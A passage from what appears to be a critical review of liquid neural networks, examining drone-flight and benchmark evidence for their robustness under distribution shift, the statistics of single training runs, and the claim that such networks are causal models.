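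The models ranked differently when a curtain covered the chair. The CfC's success rate fell from 90% to 60%, and the LSTM lost about 60% of its success rate. The NCP did slightly better than with the uncovered chair, which brought it level with the CfC. The ODE-RNN kept its usual success rate, which was only 17.5%.

Another set of tests used recorded frames instead of flights. The researchers changed the noise, brightness, contrast or saturation of the frames and fed both the original and altered versions to each network. They added up the resulting velocity commands into two flight paths and measured how far apart the paths ended. They used only the first 40% of each recording, because a recording can't show what a drone on a different path would have seen.

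The CfC's paths diverged least under all four changes. The NCP did well except when saturation changed, and the LSTM came next after the liquid networks. Path divergence measures consistency, so a network that ignored its camera would get a perfect score. All of the networks had also been trained on these four kinds of change. The LSTM did well here but poorly on the patio, which suggests that the patio test required something other than steadiness under altered colours.

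### Several chairs, and a chair that moves

In the next experiment, the drone had to visit three target chairs in a row. The team placed a yellow chair, a blue bin and two other red chairs, which differed in material and build, around them. The paper describes the weather for this test as extremely bright sunlight with glare off the chairs and, a few sentences later, as a cloudy day.

The CfC, a liquid network, reached all three chairs in 14 of 20 runs (70%). The LSTM, the best of the conventional networks, did so in 30% of its runs. The GRU-ODE and the TCN each reached the first chair in fewer than 45% of their runs and never reached the second. The scene included other objects that could plausibly have drawn the networks off course, two of which shared the target's colour.

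A hand-written rule, not the networks, decided when to go on to the next chair. While the drone flew, a program computed the saliency map of the network's front end, discarded the dim pixels and looked for the largest connected bright patch. Once that patch was big enough to correspond to a chair 2 metres away, the program took over the controls and flew the drone 1.6 metres straight up. This moved the chair out of view, and the program then returned control to the network.

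Each network was therefore repeating the one task it had been trained on, while the code and the layout of the chairs determined the order of the steps. The switching rule also affects the comparison, because a controller that flew well but had a faint or scattered saliency map might fail the hike by never triggering the switch. Because the rule checks only the size of the patch, it would respond the same way to a wrong chair.

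A further demonstration used only the CfC, with three chairs at the corners of a triangle with 10-metre sides. After the drone reached each chair, the program turned it 120 degrees to the right instead of flying it upwards. The drone flew four laps and reached 12 chairs before the researchers stopped it.

In the last task, someone carried the target chair along a figure-of-eight course with checkpoints 5 metres apart, and the score was the number of checkpoints at which the drone was still following. The CfC averaged 8.8 and the LSTM 5.8. These averages exclude runs in which the drone never began to follow, which the researchers report separately. On a sports field with glare and strong wind, only the CfC, the NCP and the LSTM ever began to follow. Once following, the two liquid networks (the CfC and the NCP) lasted only marginally longer than the LSTM, but the CfC began following more than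 twice as often as either of the other two.

Hasani described the study as a whole more modestly than its abstract does. He told MIT News that the experiments tested reasoning in "controlled and straightforward scenarios" and that more complex challenges remained before such systems could be deployed safely.

### From a scanned room to a lawn

Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, tested a larger shift by training controllers entirely in simulation and then using them to fly a real drone. Gaussian splatting turns photographs into a three-dimensional scene made of millions of soft coloured blobs, which a computer can render from any viewpoint. The team built such a scene from 430 phone pictures of an indoor flight room and added red and blue spheres as targets.

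The drone had to approach a sphere, stop in front of it, and turn left if it was red or right if it was blue. A program that knew the sphere's position flew the demonstrations. Each began with the sphere at the edge of the frame, so that every training flight also showed how to recover from a bad position. The team didn't vary the room, although researchers often do so to prepare a controller for unfamiliar places.

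The three liquid controllers were CfCs with 34 neurons that differed in the timing of their training frames. The first trained on irregularly spaced frames, between one and ten a second, and also received the elapsed time as an input. The other two trained at a steady 3 and 9 frames a second. The only conventional network tested was an LSTM trained at 3 frames a second, which the team chose because it had been the best of the non-liquid networks in 2023. Its recurrent module had 308,000 parameters, about 25 times as many as a CfC's.

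The drone had to stop at the right distance from a target and turn the right way to succeed. The table gives success rates for a single target, using the first of the two targets in the simulated room.

| Controller | Simulated room (100 runs) | Real room (40 runs) | Real lawn (40 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, irregular intervals | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| CfC, 3 frames a second | 79% | 55% | not tested |
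| CfC, 9 frames a second | 64% | 55% | not tested |
| LSTM, 3 frames a second | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

The most informative comparison is between the LSTM and the CfC with the same frame rate. Their results were fairly close in the simulated room, but in the real room the CfC succeeded 22 times out of 40 and the LSTM five times. The same pattern appeared in the woods and on the patio. With irregular intervals, the CfC succeeded eight more times, with no change in its architecture. On the lawn, the team flew only the best CfC against the LSTM, so that result doesn't separate the effect of the network from the effect of the data.

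The LSTM's performance was already uneven in the simulated room, where it passed 98% of the red targets but only 43% of the blue ones. The steady 3-frame CfC had a milder bias toward blue. Across the experiments, the most common failures were losing the target during the approach and turning in the wrong direction after a successful approach. In a later demonstration, the best CfC completed a five-target course outdoors.

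The paper's appendices report that all the controllers performed poorly when they were trained on plain computer graphics and tested in the photographic scene. The best passed the first target 23% of the time, compared with 6% for the LSTM and 3% for the CfC with irregular intervals. Quach and colleagues conclude that realistic training images are crucial for the transfer, so a liquid network is not robust to every change in appearance.

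The team also trained the main CfC design five times in the plain simulator and tested each copy on a course of up to 100 targets. Two copies averaged about 94 targets, and the other three averaged 4.5, 5.1 and 7.2. For comparison, the team trained an LSTM five times with elapsed time as an extra input, and its copies averaged between 0.6 and 9.9 targets. The mean was 41.1 for the CfC and 6.0 for the LSTM, but the medians were close, at 7.2 and 6.2. Two CfC copies did far better than any LSTM copy, while the other three scored within the LSTM's range.

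The ranking reversed on an easier test in the same simulator, where the drone had to reach one target that started in a corner of the frame. Five copies of the ordinary LSTM succeeded 95% of the time on average, against 89% for the CfC. The LSTM had evidently learned the basic manoeuvre, but it had more trouble with long sequences and a change of surroundings.

### Tests by other groups in 2026

The networks' robustness has been claimed more widely than it has been tested. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, for instance, lists performance outside the training distribution among the main advantages of liquid networks and relies on the 2023 flights as evidence. Two independent groups flew drones with liquid networks in 2026, but neither repeated the search for a target in new scenery.

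Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, studied obstacle avoidance with a laser scanner in place of a camera. They trained the controllers at about 30 updates a second, then changed the timing by testing them with fewer updates or old scans. They compared a new network based on the CfC, a standard CfC of similar size and an LSTM, with 20 simulated flights for each setting.

At 30 and at 10 updates a second, with a new scan for each update, every network succeeded on all 20 flights. At five updates a second, the new network succeeded on 12 flights, the standard CfC on ten and the LSTM on none. At 30 updates a second with a new scan only every fifth update, the LSTM succeeded on 11 flights and the standard CfC on 17.

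In this experiment, the interval between inputs varied. To test how much the time variable helped, Huang and colleagues gave their network a constant interval of a thirtieth of a second, whatever the true interval was. At five updates a second, its successes fell from 12 to five. Much of the network's advantage therefore came from receiving the true interval, which doesn't help a controller whose frames are evenly spaced. The new network also flew a real drone down an indoor corridor 20 times without a collision, but no competing controller flew the same course.

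In *LiquidMPPI*, Nazarians, Karapetyan and Hakobyan (2026) instead used the networks to predict how a small quadcopter would move in response to commands. A separate controller used those predictions to evaluate thousands of command sequences, then combined the sequences, giving the better ones more weight. The goal, a path to follow, was in the controller's code, and the networks processed no images.

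With eight units, the two liquid networks, the CfC and the LTC, completed all 100 flights on a demanding wave-shaped path in a detailed simulator, while the LSTM failed 99. A neural ODE, which is continuous-time but not liquid, also completed all 100. With 32 units, the neural ODE had the lowest average cost of the learned models, and the LTC had the highest average cost and the only failed flight. The larger networks also had ten times as much training data, so the narrower gap between models may be due to either the size or the data.

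On a real quadcopter, the eight-unit CfC followed all five ordinary paths, whereas the LSTM followed one. On the wave-shaped path, where both succeeded, the CfC's error was 0.207 metres and the LSTM's was 0.256. Nazarians and colleagues call these flights a demonstration and do not claim that the results are statistically reliable. The flights support the idea that a liquid network can do a lot with few units, which is a different advantage from flying to the correct chair.

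### The results at face value

Taken at face value, the MIT group's camera tests show that the CfC's advantage over the LSTM tends to grow as conditions differ more from training. The two performed equally well in the woods, and the CfC did better on the lawn, on the patio, from 20 metres away and in the move from simulation to reality. The exception is the switch from plain graphics to photographic images, where every controller failed. Luck in individual flights would not easily explain the whole pattern, but other explanations are possible.

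The advantage varies between types of liquid network. The 2021 study tested only the NCP, the 2024 study tested only CfCs, and the 2023 study flew both. In the 2023 study, the NCP was the best controller in the Training Woods but did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn. The CfC still did well on the lawn, but its performance dropped more than the NCP's when a curtain hid half of the chair.

The experiments also used a narrow range of targets: a red cube, a red chair, and red and blue spheres or discs. Each was a compact, brightly coloured object that the drone had to centre in its view. The scenery, weather and distance changed a great deal between training and testing, but the target's appearance changed much less, except for the turned and half-covered chair and the cardboard discs that replaced the simulated spheres.

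## How much of the advantage comes from the architecture

In the 2023 flight study, Chahine and colleagues ran a series of tuning trials for each architecture, kept the settings that gave the lowest loss, and flew the resulting model 40 times in each place. They therefore based their conclusion about CfCs and LSTMs in general on a comparison of one trained CfC with one trained LSTM.

### One trained network per architecture

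On the Urban Patio, the CfC succeeded on 27 of 40 flights and the LSTM on 11. We can work out how much uncertainty comes from having only 40 flights. For a success rate p over n flights, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range that contains the true rate, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives intervals of about 52% to 80% for the CfC and 16% to 43% for the LSTM. The intervals don't overlap, so if the team flew the same two networks on the patio again, the CfC would almost certainly outperform the LSTM again.

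But these intervals only cover what varies from flight to flight, such as wind, light and starting position. Training the same architecture on the same data a second time also produces a different network, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test images, but their scores varied far more on some kinds of corrupted image. The training data and the ordinary test did not determine how a copy would behave on unusual inputs, so that behavior depended on the random seed. The researchers called this underspecification and also found it in medical imaging and language models.

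In the drone experiment, the woods correspond to the ordinary test and the campus to the corrupted images. The CfC and the LSTM did equally well in the woods but differed on the campus. Two copies of the same architecture could also differ in this way, so the difference alone doesn't show that one architecture transfers better.

Quach and colleagues trained five CfC copies in a plain simulator. Two far outperformed every LSTM copy, and the other three did no better than the LSTMs. If the team had trained only one CfC, it would have had a 40% chance of reporting a very large advantage over the LSTMs and a 60% chance of reporting almost none.

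How large would the variation between copies have to be to explain the patio result? Let s be the standard deviation, between copies of one architecture, of the true success rate on the patio. The variance of the gap between a single CfC and a single LSTM is then

p₁(1−p₁)/40 + p₂(1−p₂)/40 + 2s².

If s is zero, the gap has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the observed 40-point gap is nearly four times that. If s is 12.5 points, the standard deviation doubles and the observed gap barely reaches the usual threshold for ruling out chance. On the lawn, where the gap was 27.5 points, an s of about 8 points would bring it down to that threshold. Nobody has measured s for these drones. More flights with the same two networks would shrink the first two terms but not 2s².

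The other tests (the range test, the turned chairs and the hikes) don't help much with this problem, because they all reused networks the team had already trained. If the CfC that flew was an unusually good copy, it would have had the same advantage in all of them.

### Tuning, size and missing rivals

The tuning procedure searched over the learning rate, its decay rate, and settings specific to each architecture, such as the number of units. For the sparse networks, it also searched over the seed that determines which neurons connect. A fully connected LSTM has no such seed, so the liquid networks had one more setting to tune.

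This was probably a small advantage, because the criterion was the loss on recorded data, which had predicted success in flight poorly in the 2021 simulations. Using that criterion means the team can't be suspected of choosing the CfC because it happened to do well on the patio. But the procedure also didn't select for transfer, so one of the discarded LSTMs might have flown better on the campus than the one the team kept.

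In the 2024 study, the LSTM's recurrent module was also far larger than a CfC's. A larger module can more easily memorise one expert's flights, so the CfC might perform better only because it is smaller. Comparing it with an LSTM of the same size would have tested this.

Tumma and colleagues point out a less obvious difference between the networks, which is how their weights are initialised. By default, TensorFlow sets the initial recurrent weights of LSTMs and GRUs to orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of the vectors they multiply. The developers' CfC code draws each weight independently from a uniform distribution, which gives matrices that stretch some inputs considerably more. TensorFlow also generates an LSTM's four recurrent matrices as one block, which gives each matrix generally smaller weights than if it were generated separately. Tumma and colleagues standardised the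 initialisation before comparing architectures. If earlier studies kept the defaults, the networks they compared differed in their initial weights as well as in their equations.

The 2023 flight study did not test several natural comparison models. The most important is the plain GRU, one of the CfC's closest relatives when frames are evenly spaced. The study did test a GRU-ODE, but this cannot stand in for the GRU because the differential equation it adds may have caused its poor results. Also missing were a simple recurrent network without gates, an LSTM with the sparse four-layer wiring, and a CfC with full connections. The last two would have separated the effect of the neuron model from the effect of the wiring.

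Transformers and memoryless networks were missing too. Chahine and colleagues acknowledge that scaling a network up is another way to make it robust, but say they didn't use very large models because a drone's onboard computer can't run them. That doesn't explain why they left out the GRU, which needs less computation than an LSTM.

All the architectures shared the same data augmentation (artificial approach sequences and random changes to colour and noise), so the comparison was fair in that respect. Chahine and colleagues report that this augmentation substantially improved the front ends of all the networks but wasn't enough to make the control itself robust in new places. The flights therefore tested the architectures under only one training recipe, and the ranking might change under another.

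### Varying the recurrent weights

Tumma and colleagues came closest to testing the parts of the architecture separately. They trained networks to imitate experts in two Atari video games, Seaquest and Alien, and in HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running two-legged robot. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each provided 100 recorded episodes. The team compared CfCs, LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks, all with 64 recurrent units, and a convolutional network with no memory.

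In each recurrent network, the team varied the rank and sparsity of the weights that carry the old state into the new one. With 64 units, these weights form a matrix of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. A low-rank version replaces the matrix with the product of two thin ones. At rank 5, the thin matrices measure 64 × 5 and 5 × 64 and hold 640 numbers in total, and the old state can influence the new one in only five independent directions. To make a network sparse, the team deleted a random share of the 4,096 connections before training. Five ranks and four levels of sparsity made 20 combinations for each architecture, and the team trained each combination three times.

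The networks then played the games themselves, for ten episodes each. To create the distribution shift, the experimenters brightened, darkened or blurred the image, added noise, or blanked out its centre. In HalfCheetah, which has no images, they disturbed the sensor readings. Each input had only a 0.1 probability of being disturbed, so about nine in ten arrived intact, which makes the test closer to brief interference than to a new environment.

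Each score is the learner's reward divided by the expert's reward under the same conditions. A score can exceed 1 because the disturbances also lower the expert's reward. The table gives the average score under shift over all 20 combinations, with the best single combination in brackets.

| Task | CfC | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 0.92 (1.28) | 0.71 (0.91) | 0.71 (0.84) |
| Alien | 0.65 (1.10) | 0.62 (0.88) | 0.71 (1.04) |
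| HalfCheetah | 0.86 (0.92) | 0.88 (0.92) | 0.86 (0.89) |

(The paper's HalfCheetah table labels two rows "LSTM". The second is in the GRU's usual place, and I have treated it as the GRU.)

The CfC leads clearly in Seaquest, and its lead is much larger under shift. With full rank and no deleted connections, it scored 0.97 against the LSTM's 0.90 on undisturbed frames and 1.28 against 0.58 under shift. The campus flights showed the same pattern, this time repeated with three training runs per network. The CfC also beat a GRU with exactly as many parameters (61,632), which scored 0.78 under shift, so size can't explain the lead.

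The result reverses in Alien, where the full CfC beat the full LSTM on undisturbed frames (1.20 to 1.00) but lost to it under shift (0.44 to 0.65). In HalfCheetah the two are close to tied. One clear win in three tasks is weak evidence that the CfC has a general advantage.

Tumma and colleagues conclude that low-rank CfCs with few deleted connections do best under shift. The Alien results support this, since the CfC's score rises from 0.44 at full rank to 1.10 at rank 5. In Seaquest, however, the full-rank CfC scored highest of all the networks. The rank-5 version scored 1.12 and the rank-16 version only 0.76, with no obvious reason why the middle rank should do worst. In Alien, two of the LSTM combinations scored 0.08 under shift, although neighbouring combinations scored around 0.8. These irregularities suggest that three training runs are too few to average out random variation between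 runs.

Deleting connections did not make the CfCs more robust in Seaquest, where their average score over the five ranks fell from 1.05 with no deletions to 0.85 with 80% of the connections gone. The LSTM's average rose from 0.68 to 0.77 over the same range, so the CfCs' lead shrank from 0.37 to 0.08. A sparse LSTM, which the drone flights did not include, might therefore have been a stronger comparison than the LSTM they used.

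### Short memory and small disturbances

The paper attributes the CfC's robustness partly to its short memory. In games like these, the right move depends mostly on the last few frames, and a network that remembers more may learn coincidental links between distant events.

The relevant quantity is the spectral radius of the recurrent weights, roughly the factor by which a signal shrinks or grows each time it passes through the loop. For large random matrices, deleting a share d of the connections reduces the radius from 1 to about √(1−d). Cutting an orthogonal matrix of size n to rank r reduces it to about √(r/n). Deleting 80% of the connections gives a radius of 0.45, which shrinks a signal to about 0.0003 of its size in ten steps. Rank 5 out of 64 gives a radius of 0.28, which shrinks it to about 0.000003. These figures are for untrained weights and ignore the gates, but sparse and low-rank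 weights still tended to have smaller radii in the trained CfCs and LSTMs. The CfCs had smaller radii than the LSTMs.

The other part concerns the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input in one step. If the norm is small, a disturbance in the memory stays small. The trained CfCs had lower norms than the LSTMs and the simple recurrent networks.

Deleting connections also lowers both quantities, but it didn't help. Tumma and colleagues attribute this to the number of directions in which a disturbance can spread. Random deletions let it spread in more directions than low rank does, which confines it to a few.

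Short memory can't fully explain the advantage. Simple recurrent networks also forget quickly, and in Seaquest they averaged 0.74, about the same as the LSTM. The temporal convolutional network in the 2023 flights had a fixed window of recent frames and hardly flew at all. The spectral norm is also weaker evidence when comparing different architectures than when comparing networks with the same one, as the authors acknowledge, because the same matrix has different effects in different equations. They ran all of these analyses on networks trained in Seaquest, the only task that the CfC clearly won. Repeating the measurements in Alien would have tested both explanations, because if the full-rank CfC had a short memory and a low norm there too, neither could be enough for robustness.

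### What remains of the four properties

Continuous time is the least supported explanation for the advantage among the four properties that the word "liquid" suggests. The drone flights had already given evidence against it, and the CfC won in Seaquest without receiving any time variable.

There is little evidence that sparse wiring accounts for the advantage. Randomly deleting connections made the CfC perform worse in Seaquest and brought no clear gain elsewhere. But the NCP's four-layer wiring is more organised than random deletion, and nobody has compared liquid controllers with that wiring to fully connected ones in flight, so the NCP wiring could still contribute.

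Small size may contribute to the advantage, since a rank-5 CfC has far fewer recurrent weights than a full-rank one and often did at least as well. But the equal-sized GRU fell well short of the CfC in Seaquest, so small size alone doesn't produce the advantage.

The remaining possible source of the advantage is the input-dependent speed, which here means the particular form of the CfC's gate. Because a CfC can't copy its old state forward directly, errors in its memory may be less likely to persist. Tumma and colleagues also found that the gates of low-rank CfCs moved further from an even mix of the two candidate states. It is unclear whether this made them behave more like simple recurrent networks, because a gate can also move away from an even mix by switching between the two candidates.

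### Comparisons by other groups

Three recent comparisons from outside the MIT group test whether liquid networks handle degraded or unfamiliar data better, though none involves a controller that acts on its observations.

The 2025 review *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* includes three small experiments and reports no repeated training runs. In the most detailed one, a CfC and a GRU predicted the condition of intensive-care patients 12 hours ahead. They were equally accurate one step ahead. When the networks predicted five steps in a row, using their own predictions as input, the CfC's error was 10–11% lower than the GRU's.

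The CfC showed no sign of special robustness when the experimenters then added noise to the patients' data. Mild noise affected both networks about equally. Under the strongest noise, root-mean-square error rose by about 40% for the CfC and 31% for the GRU, and average absolute error rose by about 50% and 47%, respectively. These increases were similar at all horizons, so under strong noise the GRU would be ahead at one step, while the CfC would keep a lead of perhaps 4% at five steps.

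The CfC did this with 11,000 parameters, compared with the GRU's 203,000. That is impressive if it is right, but the count doesn't fit the description of the CfC as two layers of 128 units. One full set of connections among 128 units already has 16,384 weights, so either the wiring was sparse or the network was smaller than described. The review states that it did not include a rigorous out-of-distribution test.

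Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, compared CfCs and LSTMs on four tasks, training each configuration once. After training, they removed part of the input for two of the tasks, one using handwritten digits recorded by a camera that registers changes in brightness and the other using drawings stored as pen strokes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

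| Input removed | Digits, CfC | Digits, LSTM | Drawings, CfC | Drawings, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.6 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| 30% | 91.8 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 74.3 |
| 50% | 71.7 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| 70% | 39.7 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |

The CfC has a large lead on the digits at 30% and 50%. The LSTM is ahead on the drawings until half the points are missing, and by then both networks are wrong more often than right. A single run of each is not enough to tell whether the difference between the tasks is real.

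The paper also recommends the CfC for predicting sepsis, because its wider version raised two false alarms, compared with 151 for the LSTM. But it detected 10% of the cases, compared with the LSTM's 22%. Any classifier can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence, so this may only show that the CfC was more conservative at the chosen threshold.

*Temporal Learning for End-Effector Position Estimation under Aerodynamic Disturbances* (Amiri, Masnavi and Janabi-Sharifi, 2026) is the most recent of the three studies and the best designed. It used a flexible robot arm that hangs below a hovering drone. Air from the rotors bends the arm, and the networks had to estimate how far this moved its tip. For the final test, the drone hovered at an altitude that was not in the training data. The team trained each network with five random seeds.

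The CfC's error averaged 22.0 mm, with a standard deviation of 1.7 mm between seeds. The GRU's averaged 27.7 mm, with a standard deviation of 2.9 mm, and a network without memory had an error of 36.4 mm. The CfC had the lowest error in all five runs, so luck in training is unlikely to explain its advantage. In cross-validation on the familiar altitudes, the CfC and the GRU were much closer, at 29.6 and 31.4 mm. This is the same transfer pattern, found by an independent group.

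The networks differed in their inputs as well as their architecture. Both had 32 recurrent units, but the CfC took sequences of 50 measurements and the GRU took sequences of 25, because Amiri and colleagues had tuned the length separately for each. The CfC also received the time elapsed between measurements. Its longer sequences fit poorly with the idea that CfCs do well because they forget quickly.

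Another result complicates the idea that liquid networks succeed by relying less on whatever changes. When the team removed altitude from the inputs and retrained, cross-validation error rose by 19% for the CfC and 8% for the GRU. The CfC had evidently made more use of altitude, yet it still did better in the final test, where altitude changed. Using altitude was reasonable, since it affects the airflow. The test covered only three experiments at one new altitude, and the GRU was slightly ahead in one of them.

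### Training, scale and how robustness is measured

Some of the liquid networks' own developers have found that training can matter more than architecture. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* (2022), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues studied how image-processing networks handle the gap between training on recordings and acting in a closed loop. In *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* (2024), the same six researchers report that with proper training, all the vision architectures they tested did equally well in familiar conditions, "contrary to recently reported results". Under distribution shift, scale was the strongest factor, whatever the architecture.

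Those experiments show that an apparent difference between architectures can disappear once each one has suitable training, though they varied the part of the network that processes images and so don't directly contradict the flight results. They also raise doubts about the emphasis on compactness. The front end holds nearly all of a liquid controller's parameters, and if larger front ends transfer better, 19 neurons behind a small one may not be the best design for a robot that can carry a bigger computer.

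Robustness to adversarial attacks is poor evidence that continuous time helps a network cope with new scenery. These attacks make tiny changes to an image, calculated from the network's gradients, to fool the network. Some neural ODEs, another kind of continuous-time network, seemed to resist them. Yifei Huang, Yaodong Yu and colleagues (2020) traced much of this resistance to the numerical solver, which distorted the gradients that the attacker needed. Attacks that didn't depend on accurate gradients still worked. The drone results don't have this problem, because new scenery such as a brick patio isn't calculated from the network's gradients.

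### The case for the original comparison

The 2023 study was still a reasonable experiment, and better controlled than much robotics research. All its networks had the same front-end design, data, augmentation and tuning procedure, and the team did not select any of them for how well they flew in unfamiliar places. Each network made 40 flights in each of four places, which is a lot given how expensive it is to train and test real drones.

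The strongest reply to the worry about single copies is that the advantage reappeared in the 2024 study, which used new CfCs trained on different data for a different task. If the 2023 CfC had just been a lucky copy, it would be surprising for all three of its successors to beat a new LSTM by more than 40 points in the real flight room. The results of Amiri and colleagues across five seeds and the Seaquest results also suggest that the advantage was not luck.

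Chahine and colleagues also try to locate the source of the difference. They argue that in some of the LSTM's failed flights, the front end had picked out the chair but the drone flew elsewhere. If so, the fault lay in the recurrent module, which is the part the study varied, or in how it worked with the front end.

So the CfC, as its developers build and train it, probably transfers better than a standard LSTM on tasks of this kind. The case for the NCP is weaker, since it did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn. The evidence doesn't show which feature of the CfC is responsible, or whether a plain GRU or a small, sparse LSTM would have done as well.

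Measuring how much of the advantage comes from the architecture would not take many more flights. Suppose that the success rates of separately trained copies of one architecture vary by 12.5 points, as in the calculation for the patio. Forty flights with one copy would then estimate the architecture's average success rate with a standard error of about 15 points. Four flights with each of ten copies would reduce the standard error to about 9 points. The only extra work would be training the additional copies, which doesn't require a drone.

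## What "causal" means in the theory of liquid networks

Suppose the CfC's advantage over the LSTM does come from its architecture. The developers explain it by saying that liquid networks are causal models. Chahine and colleagues cite the 2021 simulation study as proof and say that the networks interact with their training data "in a causal fashion". The proof is less than a page long and establishes a much weaker property than the word "causal" suggests.

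### Structural causal models

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In a recording of the drive, the braking and the light always go together, so the recording doesn't show which causes the other. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to change something. Taping over the light won't stop the driver from braking for a pedestrian.

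A structural causal model makes this difference explicit. It has one assignment for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and from random outside influences. Without the random influences, a model of the car is

brake := pedestrian
light := brake.

An intervention replaces one assignment and leaves the others unchanged. Taping over the light replaces the last line with "light := 0", and the car still brakes for pedestrians. A rival model, with "light := pedestrian" and "brake := light", fits the same recording but predicts that the tape will disable the brakes. At least one of the models is wrong about the car, and taping over the light would show which.

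The same idea works for systems that change continuously. In *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems* (2018), each variable has its own differential equation, and an intervention changes the equation, the starting value or both. For example, an experimenter might hold a variable at a constant value or pull it towards that value. The equations alone describe only the system without outside intervention, which *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2014) calls its "observational" state. The modeller has to specify what an intervention would change, and according to *Causal models for dynamical systems* (2020), the right choice depends on the experiment the model is meant to describe.

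### Dynamic causal models of the brain

The theory of liquid networks borrows dynamic causal models from brain imaging. Friston, Harrison and Penny (2003), in *Dynamic causal modelling*, introduced them with the equation

dx/dt = (A + I·B)x + C·I,

where x is the activity of the brain regions and I is the experimental input, such as words on a screen. The matrix A contains the strengths of the connections between regions when there is no input. C describes how strongly the input drives each region directly, and B how much the input changes the connections. Take a single region with A = −1, B = −1 and C = 1. An input of 1 pushes its activity up but also doubles the rate at which the activity leaks away, so the activity settles at 0.5.

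*A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues, 2019) works through a study in which people judged the meaning of words and pictures. The model includes four regions at the front of the brain. The start of each trial drove all four, through C, and the type of stimulus changed how strongly each region inhibited itself, through B. In one volunteer, written words greatly increased the self-inhibition of the lower left region, which made it less sensitive to the other three.

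This is a causal claim about a brain, and the equation alone doesn't justify it. As Zeidman and colleagues explain, the equation consists of the first few terms of a Taylor series, a standard way to approximate almost any smooth function. The claim also relies on more specific parts of the method. Each entry of x stands for a known brain region. The experimenters decided when the words appeared, so the timing can't be a result of the brain activity that followed. They can also fit models with different connections and compare how well each explains the scans, with a penalty for complexity.

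### What Proposition 1 proves

The LTC's equation looks very similar. Let R stand for the reversal potential, to keep it apart from the matrix A. The equation is then

dx/dt = (−1/τ − f)x + R·f.

If we treat the drive f as the input, this is exactly the bilinear form, with A = −1/τ, B = −1 and C = R. The input changes the leak and also acts on the state directly. But f depends on both the camera features and the network's state, so Vorbach and colleagues had to work out B and C for the actual input. In Proposition 1, they state that every LTC network "forms a dynamical causal model" if f is Lipschitz-continuous, which means that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs.

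The proof begins with the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which guarantees that a differential equation of this kind has exactly one solution from any starting state. The present state and the inputs therefore determine the future states, and Vorbach and colleagues regard this dependence of the future on the past as a causal structure.

They then calculate what they call intervention coefficients. For one neuron with f = tanh(v·x + w·I + k), where v, w and k are parameters set by training, differentiating the equation gives

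C = w(1 − f²)·R, with f taken at x = 0,
B = −w(1 − f²)·[2v·f·(R − x) + 1].

C measures how the input directly affects the state, and B measures how the input changes the state's effect on itself. Both depend on the weights, so changing the weights changes how the network responds to its input, which completes the proof.

The mathematics is correct, but the proposition puts no condition on the values of the weights, so it holds even for an untrained LTC network with random weights. It therefore can't be used to tell whether a network has learned to find the chair.

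Vorbach and colleagues note that, because the solution is unique, a solver can retrace it backwards during training to calculate the corrections to the weights. They conclude that the interventions "facilitate the learning of the causal mapping" at each training step, but they don't prove this. When they describe the experiments, they present it as a deduction from the claim that NCPs are dynamic causal models: "Therefore, they can learn the true causation of a given task."

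The word "causal" means different things in the proposition and in the task. In the proposition, a network's inputs are the causes and its states are the effects, while the causation in the task is a relation between a chair, a pilot and the pilot's commands. A brain-imaging model connects causation in the model to causation in the world because each variable is assigned to a brain region and an experimenter controls the inputs. An LTC's neurons, by contrast, don't stand for objects in the forest, and in an NCP the wiring between layers is random. The LTC's inputs are recorded frames, in which nobody has varied the target independently of the background.

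### Which other networks would qualify

Vorbach and colleagues argue that a plain neural ODE is not a causal model because its equation, dx/dt = f(x, t), has no input term, so the model can't respond to a change in the environment. They made this argument in the preprint under the heading "Neural ODEs are not causal models", although the preprint's LTC equation had no input term either. In the published paper, they added the input to the LTC equation and softened the heading to say that neural ODEs can't account for external interventions.

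The missing input is a poor reason to deny the property. One page earlier, the same paper describes dx/dt = g(x), which also has no input, as a causal structure that can process the effects of interventions. In research on causal models of dynamical systems, an intervention can change an equation or a starting value, so an equation doesn't need an input term to have a causal interpretation. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016), which Vorbach and colleagues cite, shows how to turn a differential equation into a structural causal model under certain conditions. The result covers the system's long-run behaviour and starts from a known equation, so it doesn't show that a network will find the right equation from data.

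None of the models compared with the liquid networks in the simulator was a neural ODE without an input, since it would have had to fly without camera frames. The ODE-RNN and the CT-GRU both received them.

Once a rival has an input, both parts of the proof apply to it too. Uniqueness holds for any Lipschitz equation, and a network that updates in discrete steps has it automatically, because each state and input produce exactly one next state. The intervention coefficients are also common. The ordinary leaky neuron, dx/dt = −x/τ + f, has

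C = w(1 − f²) and B = −2v·w·f·(1 − f²).

When v = w = 1, k = 0.5, R = 1, and the state and input are zero, the LTC neuron and the leaky neuron both have C = 0.79, while B is −1.51 for the LTC neuron and −0.73 for the leaky neuron. If nonzero coefficients make a network causal, both are causal.

There is a real difference between the two. If a neuron has no connection to itself (v = 0), B vanishes in the leaky neuron but not in the LTC, where the input still changes the leak. But gated networks have this property as well. An LSTM updates its memory cell by

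new cell = (forget gate)·(old cell) + (input gate)·(candidate).

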